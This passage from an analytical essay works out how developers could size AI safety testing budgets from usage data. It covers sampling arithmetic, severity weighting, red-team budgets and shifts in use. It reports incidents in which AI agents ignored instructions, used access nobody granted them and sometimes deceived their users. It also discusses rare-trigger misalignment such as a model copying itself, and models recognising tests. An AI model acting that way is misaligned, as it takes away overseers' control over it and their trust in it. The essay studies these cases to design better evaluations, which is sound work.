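Suppose a model has 100 million conversations a week, and 0.1% of them are in one risky context, such as people in a mental health crisis asking about medication. The model fails in 1 in 10,000 of these. All these figures are invented. The expected number of failures is

100,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.0001 = 10 a week.

By the 3/m rule, a tester who samples only from this context needs 3/0.0001, or about 30,000 conversations, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. A tester who samples uniformly from all traffic needs 3/(0.001 × 0.0001), or about 30 million, which is 1,000 times as many.

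The same reasoning gives a rule for setting the budget. If a context has V conversations a week and the developer will tolerate at most B failures a week, it needs about

n = 3V/B

clean samples from that context. With V = 100,000 and B = 10, n is 30,000. If the developer will tolerate only one failure a week, n is 300,000. Usage data supplies V, but the developer has to choose B.

Several things would make the real budget larger. One is that measuring how often a failure happens takes more samples than seeing it once. A sample of 30,000 would contain three failures on average, and a tester who saw exactly three could conclude only that the weekly number of failures was probably between 2 and 29.

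The tester also has to recognise the failure. Under Williams and colleagues' cautious assumptions about their auditor, the sample needs to contain about 20 cases on average. In this example, that requires 200,000 targeted conversations or 200 million uniformly sampled ones, which is two weeks of all traffic.

The tester needs a classifier to find the relevant conversations, and the classifier also makes mistakes. Suppose it catches 90% of the conversations in the risky context and wrongly flags 0.1% of all others. Each week it would flag 90,000 relevant conversations and about 100,000 irrelevant ones. The tester would need about 63,000 flagged conversations to get 30,000 relevant ones, and would never test the 10% that the classifier missed. If people describe their crisis indirectly in those missed conversations, the model may also fail most often in them.

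Very rare contexts may not supply enough conversations. A context with 1,000 conversations a week would take 30 weeks to produce 30,000. The developer could instead sample 30 responses to each of 1,000 conversations, but this works well only if the risk is spread fairly evenly across those conversations.

### How much extra attention risky contexts should get

Survey statisticians have a standard answer to how a fixed number of samples should be divided, known as Neyman allocation. If the aim is to estimate total harm, and a failure in context k does harm sₖ, the most precise estimate comes from making the number of samples proportional to

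sₖ · wₖ · √(rₖ(1 − rₖ)),

where wₖ is the context's share of use and rₖ its failure rate. The failure rates are unknown before the test, so the developer would start with those of the previous model.

Suppose the other 99.9% of conversations in the example fail once in a million, which adds about 100 failures a week. If every failure is equally bad, the risky context should get about 1% of the samples. That is ten times its share of use, but only about 10,000 samples in a test of a million, and those would contain one failure on average. If a failure in the risky context is 1,000 times as bad as one elsewhere, that context should get about 91% of the samples.

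The budget therefore depends heavily on judgements of severity, and safety tests rarely provide them. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that only 36 distinguished levels of harm. Only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels.

Signals from the conversations can help testers find risky contexts, but some are weak. A worsening mood, the signal Sheahan used, only doubles the chance of a breach of OpenAI's rules, so sampling just the conversations that show it would at best halve the number of conversations needed to find a breach. OpenAI's *Alignment Research Blog* describes a newer method, LASER, which combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to pick out the data most worth evaluating. To estimate a rate for the whole deployment from such a sample, a developer would also have to record each conversation's chance of being picked.

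### A separate budget for attacks

A developer that allocates testing by share of use would test too little for rare but catastrophic attacks. It therefore needs a separate testing budget for those attacks, measured in hours of skilled effort and based on the harm an attacker could do and how long attackers persist.

Usage data could still improve the attack test. Clymer and colleagues have to show that their red team's list of harmful requests represents what real users would ask for, and the only evidence for this in their safety case is expert assessment. A developer could compare the list with requests from past cases of misuse and add any stages of the crime that the experts missed.

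Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a representative list is hard to write when there are many routes to harm. They suggest choosing tasks that are unusually easy or close to harmless uses, since attackers who fail at those will probably fail at the rest. Logs could also help identify which harmful requests most resemble ordinary work.

### Why artificial tests sometimes agree with ordinary chats

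Part of the case for using real conversations is that OpenAI's difficult prompts correctly predicted the direction of only seven of 13 large changes between successive models. But Sheahan and Carroll found that Petri's invented high-stakes audits ranked 11 models almost exactly as ordinary WildChat chats did, with a correlation of 0.973. The two results are compatible because they come from very different comparisons.

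One difference is that the difficult prompts were used to distinguish successive models from one company, while the audits ranked models from several. Even WildChat's average correlation was only 0.57 when it was used to rank OpenAI's models on one behaviour at a time.

A simple model shows how much the range could matter. Suppose two tests measure the same tendency, each with independent errors of the same size. Their correlation is then

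V / (V + E),

where V is the variance of the true differences between models and E is the variance of the errors. A correlation of 0.973 requires the true differences to be about six times as large as the errors, in standard deviations. A correlation of 0.57 requires them to be only about 1.15 times as large. If the OpenAI models were about five times closer together than the 11 models were, the correlation would fall from 0.973 to 0.57 with no change in the quality of the tests. This is only a rough guide, because the published figures are rank correlations.

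The level of aggregation also matters, because adding up many behaviours averages out some of the errors. The figures that Williams and colleagues published for nine kinds of disallowed content allow a small check of whether this would rescue the difficult prompts:

| Model | Average failure rate on difficult prompts | Total in real use, per 100,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7.7% | 195 |
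| GPT-5.1 | 11.4% | 233 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.5% | 225 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.4% | 274 |

The combined results on the difficult prompts correctly predict the direction of all three changes, although the fall from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 in real use is small enough to be chance. They don't predict the overall order, because GPT-5 did second worst on the prompts but best in real use, and the rank correlation across the four models is zero. Combining the prompts therefore helps somewhat, but it doesn't make up for how similar the models are, and four models are too few to settle the question.

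The two findings also rest on different standards of success. Williams and colleagues compared the difficult prompts with what happened after release. Sheahan and Carroll compared Petri with another test, and two tests can agree closely even when both are wrong about deployment.

An overall audit score may be enough to show which of several companies' models needs the most scrutiny, but dividing 100,000 samples between health questions and role-play requires a separate failure rate for each.

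### When past use is a poor guide

A developer can use logs to decide how much effort the red team needs, but should leave the team free to choose its own attacks, because logs can't show which methods attackers will turn to next. The effort needed can also change from one model to the next. If a new model is much better at finding software flaws, more criminals will consider it worth attacking, and its predecessor's logs will understate their number.

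Ordinary use also changes. Williams and colleagues attribute this to new applications, world events, new tools and seasonal habits, and add that changes in privacy rules can alter which conversations a developer may replay. Some of these changes are easy to allow for. If a context's share of use triples and the model's failure rate within it stays the same, the expected failures also triple, from 10 a week to 30 in the example. But multiplying old shares can't account for a kind of use that never appeared in the old logs, because its share there is zero.

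Releasing the model to a few users first would help with new kinds of use. If 1% of users got the example model, they would have a million conversations a week, including about 1,000 in the risky context. That is enough to estimate the context's share to within about 6%, but those 1,000 conversations would contain only 0.1 failures on average. The developer could use the limited release to update the shares, then run larger targeted tests before releasing the model to everyone. The first users may not be typical, so the developer would need to check the shares again later. Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.4 in its second and third weeks of use.

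Old conversations also contain the previous model's behaviour. If that model refused a request and the user left, the logs don't show what the user would have asked next if it had agreed. In the GPT-5.4 forecasts, old conversations alone caused errors of up to about 2.5-fold. A developer could allow for this by taking 2.5 times as many samples, or 75,000 instead of 30,000 in the example. This margin comes from two similar models, so it could be far too small after a major change.

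Simulating whole conversations would address the problem more directly. Angell and colleagues outline how importance sampling could estimate how often rare failures occur over several turns, with another model playing the user. They have not tested this, and the simulated user would have to react realistically to answers that no real user has yet received.

### Agents under pressure from their tasks

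Agents can misbehave when no user is pushing them. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that by mid-October OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases in which its agents ignored instructions or took unauthorised actions. Most happened in May or June, and OpenAI often took months to discover or disclose them.

The cases Forlini describes arose in internal tests and research tasks. Typically, an agent hit an obstacle during a fairly ordinary task and used access or resources that nobody had given it. In two cases, the agent questioned in its written reasoning whether the action was ethical or permitted, but went ahead anyway. The pressure came from an unfinished task, a barrier and an available way around it. A testing budget based on the subjects of customers' chats would not account for any of these conditions.

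Developers can partly meet this objection by treating their own agent sessions as usage data. OpenAI has extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all its reinforcement learning (training by reward) and evaluation runs. It could use the monitoring records to count how often agents meet a blocked website or find a password, and to see what they do next.

The published incident lists can't supply such rates. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogues 44 cases of agents knowingly acting against their users' intentions, 25 of which combined overreach with deception. Neither this list nor OpenAI's gives the number of tasks in which the agents behaved well. The lists help with the first step of the procedure by identifying contexts to test, but they don't show how common those contexts are.

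Developers could also set the amount of testing by which situations it must cover, rather than by how often each occurs in use. Foretellix's *V&V takes on OpenAI's long-horizon incidents* was written by a co-originator of coverage-driven verification, which engineers use to test chips and self-driving cars. They list the situations a system must handle and keep generating tests until each has come up. For an agent, the list might combine ten types of tool, five obstacles and four levels of permission, which makes 200 situations. Testing each one 3,000 times without a failure would put an upper bound of about 1 in 1,000 on its failure rate. That would take 600,000 tasks, about 11 times as many as OpenAI replayed for GPT-6 Astra.

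The delays in OpenAI's disclosures also matter for the fifth step. If a developer takes three months to notice a problem that causes ten failures a week, about 130 failures will have happened by then. A budget that relies on correction after release therefore has to include enough monitoring to find problems quickly.

### Failures with a rare trigger

A model might behave well until a particular situation arises, such as a chance to copy itself to another computer. If that situation never appears in the logs, its share of use is zero, and so is the estimated failure rate, however badly the model would behave. Targeted sampling helps only if someone has already thought of the situation.

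Clymer and colleagues deal with this by argument instead of measurement. In their safety case, they dismiss rare misalignment because the assistant can't cause large-scale harm on its own, and because such misalignment is unlikely to coincide with a criminal's attempt to get help. That is reasonable for the chat assistant they describe, but the claim about large-scale harm is much harder to defend for an agent that can break into other people's systems.

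The best available reply is to create possible triggers deliberately, as Petri does with its invented scenarios. Such tests can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it will occur. They also depend on the tester's imagination and on the model not recognising the test. Yu and colleagues found that 170 of 210 existing benchmarks tested only known risks with predefined prompts, and just two looked for risks that nobody had foreseen.

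### No published example yet

None of the developers and evaluators named so far has published a testing budget derived from usage data. Others may have, and a company could set one without publishing it.

To set a testing budget, a developer would start with the failure rate it was willing to accept and work out the sample size. The nearest examples do the reverse. Williams and colleagues, like Sheahan and Carroll, started with a sample size and worked out the rarest failure it would reliably reveal. Clymer and colleagues do start with an acceptable level of harm, but they rely on experts to estimate how many people will attempt misuse and for how long.

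OpenAI already has most of what it would need for ordinary ChatGPT use, but it would also have to state how many failures of each kind it considers acceptable.
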